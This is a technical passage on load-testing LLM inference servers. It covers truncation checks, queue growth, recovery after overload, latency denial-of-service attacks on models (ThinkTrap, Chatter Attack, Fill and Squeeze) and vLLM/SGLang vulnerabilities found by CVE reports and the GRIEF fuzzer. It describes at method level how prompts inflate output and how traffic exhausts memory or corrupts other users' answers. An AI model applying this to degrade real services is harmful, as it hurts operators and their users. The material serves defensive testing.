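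A tester can detect the loss by putting a random code in the first message, filling the conversation to the required length and asking for the code at the end. The code should be in a user message, because Ollama tries to keep the system message, which holds the operator's instructions. The tester can also put other codes in the middle and near the end, in case the software cuts text there. The test should be run with both one long message and many short ones, because some software drops whole messages.

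A wrong answer doesn't prove truncation, because models sometimes miss facts in long texts they received in full, so the tester also needs to run the same test at lengths known to fit. If the model recalls the first code in 19 of 20 conversations just below the suspected limit and in none of 20 just above it, truncation is the likely explanation. A prompt-token count lower than the number of tokens sent is stronger evidence. Latency can also reveal truncation. If a server cuts every prompt over 75,000 tokens to 72,000, prompts of 80,000 and 120,000 tokens take the same time to prefill, so the sweep's latency curve goes flat above 75,000. A tester who looked only at latency might mistake this for good performance.

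Input can also disappear because of load instead of length. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in a gateway, a program that passes requests on to several model providers. Two tasks read the same conversation history, each added a turn, and whichever saved last overwrote the other's turn. Every request returned 200, the HTTP code for success. Pandey and Singh, who work at a gateway company, noticed the fault only because scores on their test of conversational continuity fell when many sessions ran at once. The planted-fact test is therefore worth repeating under load, with conversations short enough to fit easily and some overlapping requests in the same session.

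### Finding the limit with rising load

The outcomes of single requests, together with the queue, show what state the service is in.

| State of the service | Queue while the load is constant | Requests | After the load falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing gracefully | Levels off | Nearly all complete, more slowly but within the limit | Latency returns to its earlier level |
| Saturated with a bounded queue | Stays at or below a set maximum | Some complete and the server cleanly refuses the rest | Refusals stop and latency returns to its earlier level |
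| Failing | May keep growing | Many time out, or any hang, crash or lose input without notice | Service may stay slow |

To find the point where slowdown becomes failure, the tester raises the load in steps and holds each step long enough to see whether the queue levels off. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, used 300-second steps, multiplied the arrival rate by 1.5 each time, and stopped when the queue grew by at least 0.1 requests per second. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an Nvidia H100, they stopped at 3.388 arrivals per second, when the queue was growing by 0.605 requests per second. The server was therefore handling about 2.78 requests per second, which they took as its capacity.

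Those settings would not suit every server. At 0.30 arrivals per second, the five-request server is 20% over its limit, but its queue grows by only 0.05 requests per second, below Zhang and Wang's threshold. In 300 seconds, about 90 requests would arrive, give or take nine or ten by chance, so an excess of 15 could easily be random. After an hour, the excess would be 180 and the random variation about 33. The threshold should be a fraction of the server's capacity, and slow servers need longer steps.

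The results also depend on how the tester generates load. *LLMRunner* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which send requests at a set rate, from closed-loop tests, in which a fixed number of simulated users each wait for an answer before sending another request. With ten closed-loop users, the five-request server can never have more than five requests waiting, because users send nothing new while they wait. An open-loop test is therefore needed to show a queue that keeps growing. A closed-loop test is better for estimating what a known number of patient users would experience.

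An average over the whole test can hide the overload. *Cascade* (2026) considers a server whose load alternates between 2.5 and 7.5 requests per second every ten minutes. If the server could handle 5.5 requests per second, the average load of 5 would look safe, but the queue would reach 1,200 requests by the end of each busy period. The tester should plot the queue over time and include any queue in front of the model's server, such as one in a gateway.

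A server with a bounded queue has to refuse requests when the queue is full, so a refusal rate of zero isn't necessarily good. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) tested a policy that postponed requests under overload and never rejected any. Useful completions collapsed because the excess requests piled up in the queue.

The maximum queue length should depend on how long clients will wait. Zhang and Wang tried a limit of 338 waiting or running requests in vLLM, about as many as the server could complete in the 120 seconds before a client gave up. With that limit, service recovered after an overload in only half the runs. With a limit of 100, or about 36 seconds of work, it recovered as quickly as their test could detect. During the overload, however, clients received only 41% of the answers they requested, compared with 52% with no limit.

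### Choosing a latency limit

No single latency limit suits every service. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) contrasts code completion, which has short prompts and needs fast answers, with summarization, which has long prompts and long answers. A programmer who is typing may ignore a suggestion that takes two seconds, while someone who leaves 500 reports to be summarized overnight won't notice a ten-minute wait.

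*Cascade* measures overload as the time needed to clear the queue divided by the target time to first token. After an hour of excess load, the five-request server has 720 seconds of work waiting. The ratio is 360 for a chat service with a 2-second target and 0.2 for an overnight job that can wait an hour. But the overnight service's queue is still growing and would exceed the one-hour limit after about five hours, so latency limits can't replace the check on queue growth.

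One server may need several latency limits. *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) describes an interactive answer that needs a token every 10 milliseconds alongside a batch request that can wait 50 milliseconds. The paper also recommends recording each deliberate breach of a limit so that an average doesn't hide it. A tester can likewise report the share of requests that met the limit for each use.

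The tester should choose the limit before seeing the results, because a limit chosen afterwards can be set to let almost any result pass. A good starting point is the time at which the answer stops being useful or the client gives up. The client's timeout is especially important in recovery tests, because many clients resend the request after giving up.

### Testing whether the service recovers

After an overload, the tester returns the load to its ordinary level and watches until the service recovers. The five-request server has 180 requests waiting after an hour at 0.30 arrivals per second. If arrivals then fall to 0.20 per second, the queue shrinks by 0.05 requests per second and takes another hour to clear. A tester who stopped after ten minutes would wrongly conclude that the server was stuck.

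Zhang and Wang sent requests at 60% of capacity for two minutes, at 270% for 107 seconds, and then at 60% again for 12 minutes. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens, and clients gave up after 120 seconds. The service counted as recovered once at least 98% of requests succeeded on time in two consecutive minutes and the queue was nearly empty. Zhang and Wang varied whether clients retried up to three times and whether the server cancelled its work when a client gave up.

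| Retries | Cancellation | Requests after the overload that got an answer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 480–540 seconds |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 360 seconds |
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

Even in the first row, over a quarter of the later requests went unanswered before the service recovered, so this wasn't a graceful slowdown. With retries on, each request could become four, raising the load from 60% of capacity to about 240%. Cancellation didn't solve this because a typical retry waited almost its full 120 seconds and began prefill less than half a second before its client timed out. The server then dropped the work, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Smaller overloads did less harm, and the service recovered even with retries after a pulse at 150% of capacity left 54 seconds of work.

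A tester who replays requests without retries could therefore pass a service that would fail with real clients. Server metrics can also mislead. vLLM's count of prompt tokens includes a prompt only after its first output token appears. In detailed traces with retries and cancellation on, the count missed a third to half of the prompt tokens the server had processed, so an operator relying on it would have greatly underestimated how much work the GPU was doing.

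*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses the term metastable failure for a failure that persists after its original cause has gone. Retries are the usual example, but Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, found another cause in services for agents. An agent resends its growing conversation with every call, so these services depend heavily on prefix caching. When too many sessions are active, the server discards caches it will soon need and has to recompute them. Calls then take longer, so sessions stay active longer and more of them compete for the cache.

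Lu and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions at 3.3 new sessions per minute, using SGLang on two H100 GPUs. The server used only a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and the median time to first token was about 0.2 seconds. The server recovered within 20 minutes from a ten-minute surge that raised the arrival rate by 33%. After a ten-minute surge that doubled the arrival rate, the median rose to about 60 seconds and didn't recover. Over the following hour, sessions that met the latency targets fell from 138 to 17, although arrivals had returned to a rate the server had previously handled easily.

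In Lu and colleagues' simulations, servers in the same state after a surge recovered under light load but stayed slow under heavier load. Recovery tests therefore need ordinary traffic after the surge. A tester who stopped all traffic and then sent one short prompt could miss the problem.

In a related experiment on the same hardware, Lu and colleagues ended all the sessions left over from a burst, and service recovered within two minutes. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) also found that suspending work already under way restored agent services far more reliably than refusing new requests. Operators who respond to overload only by refusing new requests should therefore test whether this restores service at the ordinary load.

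## Whether one expensive request harms other users

Three recent papers give very different impressions of how much one request delays other users when it takes two minutes to answer.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that five prompts a minute raised a server's latency by up to 100 times and cut its throughput to as little as 1% of its original level. In extreme cases, the service failed completely. They had searched for 20-token prompts that make models write very long answers, with output capped at 4,096 tokens, and simulated the attack on their own server, which had 16 Huawei Ascend processors. Their slides for NDSS, a security conference, give the rate as 5 to 10 prompts a minute and specify that the latency is time to first token (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

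In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) made R1-7b, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, give answers up to 31.5 times as long as usual. On school mathematics problems, the average answer grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens. They also report slower service on a server with one Nvidia A800 GPU and, in their introduction, complete service failure in extreme cases.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found almost no harm to other users in ordinary conditions. They ran Qwen3-8B under vLLM on an Nvidia L40S, a 48 GB card, and made 50 to 75% of the requests hostile, using an earlier attack called LoopLLM that makes models repeat themselves. Other users' time to first token rose by about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per output token by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds. Later in the paper, with the same model and type of GPU, other users waited at least 75 times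 as long as normal, the main difference being that the server had run out of memory.

### Why spare memory protects other users

With continuous batching, a server runs up to a set number of requests together, each in its own slot. A request with a very long answer occupies its slot for a long time, but requests in the other slots still finish, and new ones replace them at the next decode step.

Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the delay. If the batch has B slots and the server needs T seconds to prefill a hostile request, then:

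average increase in another user's time to first token ≤ T / B

With 16 slots and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, each hostile request delays a newcomer's first token by at most 6.25 milliseconds. This limit is the same whether the hostile answer is 100 or 100,000 tokens long. It holds only while the server has free memory and its utilization is below 1 − 1/B, where B is the number of slots, or about 94% for 16 slots. Below that level, the other 15 slots can handle everyone else's requests.

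As hostile requests accumulate, other users are less likely to find a free slot. If long answers to those requests occupy 12 of the 16 slots, other users share the remaining four, and a queue forms once they need more than that. If the long answers occupy all 16, no other request can start until one of them finishes, even if half the memory is free.

The bound is also an average, and its derivation assumes that the prefill work is spread evenly over the slots, which is a poor approximation for long prompts. The 32,768-token prompt from the earlier sweep takes about 11 seconds to prefill, so the bound is 0.7 seconds with 16 slots. But if the server runs that prefill in one piece, a user who arrives just after it starts waits nearly 11 seconds. With one such prompt a minute, about 18% of users would arrive during a prefill and wait 5.5 seconds on average. Averaged over all users, the delay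 would be 1.0 second, already above the bound. The formula is more reliable for the attacks that Wang and colleagues had in mind, which use short prompts to get long answers.

Continuous batching protects other users less once an answer has begun. Every decode step reads the caches of all the running requests, so one long answer slows the rest. Wang and colleagues timed each GPU operation separately and found that attention took longer as the total cache grew, while the time for operations that don't read the cache stayed the same.

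The arithmetic from the prompt-length sweep gives a rough limit on how much a single request can slow other users. At Qwen3-8B's configured limit of 40,960 tokens, one request holds 6.0 GB of cache. The GPU has to read this cache in addition to 16.4 GB of weights, so other users' tokens would take up to 37% longer. An answer to a short prompt would take more than 20 minutes to reach the token limit.

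### What happens when memory is full

Each request's cache grows as its answer gets longer, so a server can admit a group of requests with memory to spare and run out minutes later. It then stops admitting new requests. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first one in the queue needs more memory than is free, shorter requests behind it have to wait even if they would fit.

vLLM sometimes also has to evict requests that are already running. It typically evicts the most recently admitted request and returns it to the front of the queue. Long-running requests are older, so the evicted request often belongs to another user.

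At the speed assumed in the earlier sweep, recomputing the evicted request's cache would take about 0.9 seconds for 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer, and 1.9 seconds for 8,192. If memory is still short, the server may soon evict the request again and have to repeat that work.

Wang and colleagues built an attack called Fill and Squeeze that keeps a server near this limit. They compared it with three earlier attacks designed only to produce long answers. The table shows other users' average time to first token under vLLM, in seconds. The last two columns show the results for Fill and Squeeze with two kinds of prompts.

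| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain text | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The paper's best-known figure, an increase of 75 to 742 times, is for the plain-text version relative to no attack, and it covers only the Qwen and Gemma models. The factor is 68 for the DeepSeek model, and about 800 for Gemma with the ExtendAttack prompts.

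The paper also claims an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks, but this depends heavily on the attack and model being compared. On Qwen3-8B, the stronger version of Fill and Squeeze made users wait 20 times as long as LoopLLM did and about 300 times as long as Engorgio, which itself caused no delay. On the DeepSeek model, the wait was only 1.2 times as long as under ExtendAttack, and the plain-text version did less harm than ExtendAttack alone.

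The LoopLLM results help explain the disagreement between the papers. In the earlier experiment, LoopLLM raised other users' time to first token by no more than 5.7%. Here, on the same model, it raised the average twelvefold, the 99th percentile reached 58 seconds, and vLLM made 1,104 evictions. Wang and colleagues' statement that earlier attacks are largely ineffective therefore applies only while the server has spare memory. An attack designed without regard to the scheduler can still fill the memory if it produces enough long answers.

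These averages don't show how unevenly the delay falls on users. For Qwen3-8B under the plain-text attack, the average was 11 seconds and the 99th percentile was 400 seconds. The slowest 1% of requests therefore account for at least roughly 4 of the 11 seconds, and a typical user may have waited much less than the average. For the DeepSeek model under LoopLLM, the average of 1.07 seconds was higher than the 99th percentile of 0.56 seconds, so nearly everyone got a prompt response and fewer than one user in 100 waited a very long time.

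The serving software also affects which users are slowed and how. When SGLang admits a request, it reserves memory for up to 4,096 tokens of future output, so it stops admitting requests while some memory is still unused. On Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM raised the average time to first token to 12.65 seconds under SGLang, compared with 1.80 seconds under vLLM. Once a request was admitted, however, its tokens took 55 milliseconds each under SGLang, compared with 114 under vLLM.

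The SGLang results for Gemma are harder to interpret. All four attacks made users wait between 175 and 267 seconds, including Engorgio, which had no effect on Gemma's users under vLLM. The SGLang server may have been overloaded before the attacks began, and Wang and colleagues' table has no attack-free run on SGLang to rule this out.

Other users' waits fell considerably when Wang and colleagues gave the model more memory by splitting it across four GPUs instead of two, and with eight GPUs an attack of the same strength no longer worked. The attacks also failed to delay users of Llama-3.1-8B, whose time to first token stayed below the 144 milliseconds measured without an attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model ending its answers early and to a maximum context of 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1 can handle 131,072 tokens, as in the measurements quoted in the prompt-length sweep, so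 the lower limit probably came from how the test was configured. If so, the result is evidence that a token limit protects other users, and another server running the same model may be less safe.

### Why the papers disagree

The next table sets the experiments side by side. The last row is the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B.

| Server | Hostile traffic | Memory during the attack | Time to first token |
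|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Ascend processors | 5–10 requests a minute | Use doubled, and some processes crashed | Up to 100 times as long |
| One A800, vLLM | 2 of 20 requests a minute | 17.3% of the cache in use | 22.4 → 40.1 milliseconds |
| One L40S, vLLM, batch of 16 | 50–75% of requests | No shortage | 3–5.7% longer |
| One L40S, vLLM with default settings | 180 requests per run | Full, with 618 evictions | 0.15 → 11.05 seconds |

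The A800 results agree with the low-harm findings better than *Chatter Attack*'s introduction suggests. Time to first token rose by 79%, but the baseline was so low that this added only 18 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice. More than 80% of the cache was still free. Miao and colleagues give these figures as averages for the whole server, apparently including the hostile requests, so the effect on other users alone could differ somewhat.

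The reported fall in throughput from 78.8 to 60.3 tokens per second is probably a fall in the speed of each answer, not in the server's total output. In the paper's other tests, the same model wrote about 90 tokens per second when answering ordinary questions. The server had an average of 2.2 requests running before the attack and 17.4 during it. If the speeds are per answer, each answer slowed by nearly a quarter while the server's total output rose about sixfold, from about 170 to 1,050 tokens per second.

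Miao and colleagues tabulate no server failures, and the highest cache use in their tables is 43.8%. They do describe severe congestion when they raised the share of hostile requests from 10% towards 100%. The figure of 17.4 requests running at once in their main test is also hard to explain. At the measured speed, two hostile requests a minute that each reached the stated cap of 16,384 tokens would keep about nine requests running, and ordinary traffic would add about two, for a total of about 11.

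The batch limit probably explains much of the difference between the two L40S experiments. By the earlier calculation, the L40S has room for about 180,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B's cache. Sixteen requests would fill it only if they averaged more than 11,000 tokens each, so a limit of 16 may have been enough to prevent a memory shortage. vLLM's default settings normally allow hundreds of requests to run together, so memory can run out long before the batch reaches its limit.

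Two features of the 16-slot test may also have made the harm look smaller. First, the batch size was fixed, so each hostile request replaced an ordinary one. With 12 hostile requests, the four ordinary users competed with fewer other ordinary users. Second, the baseline was slow. If 5 milliseconds was a 7% increase, each token took about 70 milliseconds before the attack. That is twice as long as in the attack-free runs of the later experiment, where the same 5 milliseconds would have been a 14% increase.

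*ThinkTrap*'s results are harder to reconcile with the others, because five 4,096-token answers a minute should be a light load for a server with continuous batching. At 50 milliseconds per token, each answer would take 205 seconds, so about 17 would be running at any time. If the model were Qwen3-8B, these answers would take up about 35,000 tokens of cache on average, a fifth of what one L40S can hold. Li and colleagues had 16 processors, although a much larger model could have used most of their memory for its weights.

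Different batching could explain the result. If the server ran requests in fixed groups, or had only a few slots, each 205-second answer would delay every request queued behind it, and a hundredfold delay would be unsurprising. The slides contain two hints that this may have happened. Li and colleagues report that GPU memory use doubled and that some processes crashed at the memory limit, whereas vLLM reserves its memory at start-up and evicts requests when the cache is full. They also tried making the server switch to other requests after about 1,024 tokens, and found that this kept one prompt from taking over the GPUs. A server with continuous batching already advances all its running requests at every decode step, so this change would help it less.

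The fall in throughput to 1% remains unexplained. An attack that causes long answers should raise a server's total token output, as it seems to have done on the A800. If the total fell to 1%, the hostile requests were getting hardly any tokens either. Crashed processes or constant recomputation could cause that, but long answers alone could not. The figure would make more sense if it counted only the tokens that ordinary users received.

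The absolute size of the delay is also uncertain, because the introduction and the slides give it only as a ratio. Given each GPU's baseline, a hundredfold increase would mean a wait of about 2 seconds on the A800 and 15 seconds on the L40S.

### Measuring a bystander's latency

A tester can measure how well a particular server isolates its users by sending it two streams of requests from separate clients. One is a test stream of expensive requests, and the other is a bystander stream of short, ordinary requests that arrive at random times, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Each client records its own failed requests, time to first token, time per output token and longest gap between tokens. Averaging the two streams together could make a long delay to a test request look like harm to other users.

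The test stream doesn't need attack prompts, because testers can fix the output length on their own server, as in the earlier sweeps. A request with a fixed output length puts much the same load on the server as a hostile prompt that produces an answer of that length.

The tester then runs the same two streams with different cache sizes. Suppose the test stream is four requests to Qwen3-8B on the 48 GB card, started together and each growing to 8,192 tokens. They use at most 18% of the full cache of about 180,000 tokens. If the tester starts vLLM with a cache of only 20,000 tokens, or 2.9 GB, the same requests fill it when each reaches about 5,000 tokens, roughly two and a half minutes into the run. Because only the cache size has changed, any additional delay to the bystanders comes from the memory shortage. The context limit should be the same in both runs and low enough for the longest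 permitted request to fit in the smaller cache.

With the full-size cache, each test request should take a little over four minutes. The bystanders' time per output token should rise by at most 29%, and their time to first token should hardly change. If their first tokens arrive much later, the server is failing to isolate its users even with memory to spare, and the tester should check the number of slots, the batching method and whether long prefills run in one piece. With the small cache, the tester should see evictions in vLLM's metrics and can measure how long the bystanders wait. The bystander results show behavior at saturation only if the cache was full while the bystanders' requests were waiting or running, so a run that ends after two minutes would miss the effect.

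Two control runs help separate the delay caused by an expensive request from delay with other causes. In one, the tester sends only the bystander stream. In the other, the tester replaces the test requests with ordinary ones, which shows how much delay any four additional requests would cause.

Controls are necessary because tokens sometimes arrive late on healthy servers too, and a tester could easily blame such a delay on the attack. Wang and colleagues observed a commercial deployment of a 235-billion-parameter model under ordinary traffic, with the cache never more than 63% full. In the busiest period, 56 of nearly 4 million gaps between pieces of streamed text lasted more than a second, and the longest was 1.3 seconds.

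The test needs many bystander requests, because a memory shortage can cause very long delays for a few users without affecting the rest. Estimating the 99th percentile wait takes about 299 bystander requests in each condition, by the calculation in the prompt-length sweep. The tester should also report the median and longest waits. Repeating the test at peak ordinary traffic is useful too, because ordinary users' requests also fill the cache and leave less room for the test requests.

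As with sponge examples, ratios alone can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with two kinds of ordinary traffic, the attack increased the average wait 76-fold, to 11.05 seconds, for short instructions and 41-fold, to 2.57 seconds, for long conversations. The waits differed by a factor of more than four, although the ratios differed by a factor of less than two.

On a commercial API, the other users are real customers, so a tester should not try to fill the server's memory. Wang and colleagues limited their work on the commercial deployment to passive observation for this reason. A tester can still send one long request within the provider's normal limits and time a few short requests sent alongside it. If the short requests are no slower, that is weak evidence about busier hours, and the provider may have sent the long request to a different machine.

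## Memory bugs and crashes that a smooth curve does not predict

The predictions in the earlier sections hold only while the serving software works as intended. A bug can make a server fail suddenly at one value of a setting, or only when certain requests overlap. A prompt-length sweep can miss both kinds of failure because it sends plain text, usually one request at a time, and changes only the length.

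### An image limit changed for the whole server

CVE-2026-116177, listed in the public CVE catalogue of known software flaws, lets anyone who can reach a vLLM server use up its memory with image requests. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that the flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and that version 0.25.0 fixes it.

The fault is in the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of Nvidia models that accept images and text. When that code starts, it changes the maximum image size in Pillow, the Python library that decodes the images. Pillow has this limit because a small file can decode to a huge image. At three bytes per pixel, an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels takes up 300 MB once decoded.

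Pillow keeps a single limit for the whole program, so a change made for one model affects every image decoded afterwards. Ferris doesn't give the new value, but he describes the resulting memory use as unbounded, which suggests the code removed the limit or set it far too high. A safer design leaves the shared limit alone and checks each image's dimensions before decoding it. Testers should run image tests after the model's image code has started, because the server might refuse an oversized image before then and accept it later.

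These details come from one short news report citing the project's advisory, so they deserve some caution. Ferris wrote in late October 2026 that vLLM had patched the flaw that week, but the fix must be older because vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was out by the end of August.

The images fill the server's RAM, not the GPU's memory, so nvidia-smi and vLLM's KV cache usage metric can stay flat until the operating system kills the server. The tester also needs to record the server process's RAM use.

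Ferris reports a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For a flaw that takes down a service but doesn't expose or alter data, the score depends partly on whether the attacker needs an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* lists two scores for an earlier vLLM flaw: 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which assumed the attacker needs no account, and 6.5 from Red Hat, which assumed the attacker needs an ordinary account. The score also leaves out how long a server takes to restart, and Ferris argues that it understates the harm to operators of expensive GPU machines.

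### Flaws in request size and parameters

Several earlier vLLM flaws also had little to do with prompt length. Clients can request several answers to one prompt, and vLLM set no maximum on the number, according to *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source flaws. The server copied the request once per answer in a loop that blocked all other requests, including the health checks operators use to see whether it is running. Its RAM use could grow by gigabytes per second until the operating system killed it.

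NixOS, a Linux project that tracks such flaws, lists this one in every version from 0.1.0 until 0.19.0 and notes that the copying happened before the request reached the scheduling queue. A tester watching the queue would have seen no sign of overload. GitLab's *vLLM Denial of Service via the best_of parameter* (2024) describes a very similar flaw in a parameter that makes the server write several answers and return the best. The developers evidently fixed one parameter without checking the other.

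A limit may also fail to cover every route into the server. vLLM had a default limit of 32 video frames, but one way of sending frames bypassed it, so a single request could make the server decode thousands, according to NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count*. This bug apparently has two CVE entries, which Red Hat scores at 7.5 (*CVE-2026-5497*) and 6.5 (*CVE-2026-34755*). Counting entries or comparing scores can therefore mislead readers about how many flaws a program has and how serious they are.

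vLLM rejects audio files over 25 MB by default, but versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read the whole file into memory before checking its size, according to *CVE-2026-55646* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. An oversized file could therefore use server memory even when the request was correctly refused. Files within the limit could also expand when decoded. Corgea's *vLLM*, a security company's copy of another advisory, describes a 25 MB recording that grew to about 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times its size.

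Very small inputs can also crash a server. Lutra Security's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models via image payload* (2026) reports that a single-pixel image could crash vLLM when it was running models built on Idefics3. The crash came from mismatched array dimensions, not a lack of memory, so nobody could have predicted it from a memory graph.

### How GRIEF tests overlapping requests

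Each of those flaws could do harm with a single request, but other bugs appear only when several valid requests overlap. There are far too many possible combinations to write tests for by hand. One way to search them is fuzzing, which is automated testing with many varied inputs. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a fuzzer called GRIEF for this purpose at the University of Maryland and described it in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*.

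GRIEF's test input is a trace, a timed list of events such as sending a request, waiting, cancelling or disconnecting. GRIEF runs traces on a live server, keeps those that cause odd behavior or put the server under pressure, and builds new ones from them. To do this, it can shift events in time, add, remove or alter them, or join parts of several traces. For example, it can time requests that fill the prefix cache to coincide with others that need a lot of memory, because bugs in reusing cached data are more likely to appear when the server is also discarding some of it.

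Each request has a label that determines its prompt text. GRIEF can therefore send the same prompt alone, among other requests or with different server settings, so any change in the answer is not caused by the prompt.

After each trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, much slower first tokens, corrupted answers and cache memory that the server hasn't released. It flags traces with any of these problems but doesn't yet count them as bugs, because healthy servers also have random delays and can give slightly different answers when they batch requests differently. GRIEF then replays the flagged traces under controlled conditions. If an answer differs from the original, it finds the first token that changed and compares the probabilities that the model gave the old and new tokens during the replay.

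Suppose the new token had a probability of 41% and the old one 39%. A tiny rounding difference could have switched them, so GRIEF would discard the case. If the probabilities were 98% and 0.1%, rounding would be a very unlikely explanation, and GRIEF would classify the change as a real fault. The comparison works only if the replay is free of the fault, because two answers corrupted in the same way would match.

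GRIEF can also track KV cache blocks directly to detect one request using another's data before any answer looks wrong. It reports such a fault only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a half-billion-parameter model to keep the tests fast. They tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1.

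| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers or data shared between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown of other users' requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper counts 15 vulnerabilities, ten of them confirmed and two with CVE identifiers, although its table adds up to only 13. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university, reports that the total had risen to 16 by July 2026, with ten confirmed and four CVE identifiers. Only six of the 13 in the table affect availability, and developers had confirmed three of those. The total is therefore a poor measure of how easily requests can slow or crash these servers.

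One of the vLLM flaws let a single client block almost all other clients' requests. Eight ordinary clients were using a server with an H100 GPU, and their median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds. Another client then sent the same valid request repeatedly for 47 minutes, never more than one at a time. During that period, only 16 ordinary requests received a first token, compared with 3,618 in the baseline period. The median wait for those 16 was 18.8 seconds. That median and the paper's claim of a 1,361-fold increase both understate the harm because they leave out requests that never received a token. The server reported no errors, and latency returned to normal once the extra client stopped.

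Each decode step of the hostile request needed extra work from the CPU, and the operating system kept interrupting the part of vLLM that directs the GPU, so the GPU sat idle between steps despite having spare capacity. In the experiments on shared servers, free memory and free slots kept the delay from a long answer small, but only because that part of vLLM was running normally. The slowdown might be smaller with a larger model, because the GPU would spend longer on each step and the CPU work would take up a smaller share of the total time.

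The SGLang crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model for different users. It required a nearly full cache, prompts of mixed lengths, requests for several adapters and a sudden burst of arrivals. The server could handle each condition alone, but the combination made its record of the adapters in use stop matching the ones it had loaded, and the program stopped. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, and replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The log contained normal responses until just before the crash, so a tester who kept only the last request would have had little chance of reproducing it.

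The corrupted answers are a different kind of harm, because the server stays up and responds normally. Zhao and colleagues tested one such bug, which has a CVE identifier, using Qwen3-8B. They gave the model school mathematics problems alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggers the bug. On one problem, the model gave the correct answer, 87, in all ten runs alone, but answered 63 in all ten runs alongside the trigger. Changing the trigger's text did not change the corrupted answers, so the attacker wasn't controlling their content. Brachfeld reports that some of the flaws also exposed one user's private prompt in another user's session, which is more serious than the wrong answers in this experiment.

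This bug can also distort a test of output length. On another problem, the model reached the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until the run cut the text off. The scoring program took the last number it found, 40, as the answer. A tester who saw only the token count could attribute the long output to overthinking instead of the cache bug.

### Adding these cases to a sweep

For each setting a client controls, the tester can send the smallest valid value, the largest valid value and one just above the limit. These settings should include the number of answers, image dimensions, video frames and audio length. The tester should also try every format and upload route the server accepts. If a setting has no limit, the tester can raise it gradually on an isolated machine with capped memory. The tester should also record the server's peak RAM during refused requests, since the client would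 see the audio flaw as a clean refusal.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since eight settings with three values each have 6,561 combinations. A good start is a set of fewer than 20 runs that includes every pair of values, but it could easily miss a bug like the SGLang crash, which needed four conditions at once. Random combinations or a fuzzer can cover some of the rest.

A concurrent test should mix short and long prompts, text and images, and any adapters the service offers. Some clients should cancel their requests in the queue, some during prefill and some during decode. When the traffic ends, the tester should check that cache use falls back, as in the sweep. The tester can also send a few problems with known answers throughout the run, after checking that the model solves them reliably both alone and alongside ordinary requests.

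Some faults appear only after thousands of requests. GitLab's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025) describes a cache in RAM for compiled grammars, which are rules that force an answer into a set format. An attacker could fill the cache with a stream of very short requests. If each request left 1 MB behind, a server with 64 GB of free RAM would run out after about 64,000 requests, or nearly nine hours at two per second. The roughly 800 requests in the first series of the earlier sweep would use only 0.8 GB. The tester should vary the requests, as in the sweep, and continue until memory use levels off or is clearly still rising.

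Monitoring tools can also fail during a long run. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which reports GPU memory and activity, could run out of memory when it received many requests at once. A gap in the readings may mean that the monitor crashed while the model's server kept running.

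### Repeating the tests after updates

An update can introduce a flaw as well as remove one. Moving from vLLM 0.21 to 0.23 would have introduced the audio-upload flaw. Moving to 0.25.0 would have fixed the Nemotron-VL flaw, but Mondoo's *CVE-2026-78684* describes another missing pixel limit, in video decoding, that remained until 0.27.0. Most operators can't review all the changes themselves, since version 0.28.0 alone contains 584 commits (sets of code changes) from 270 contributors.

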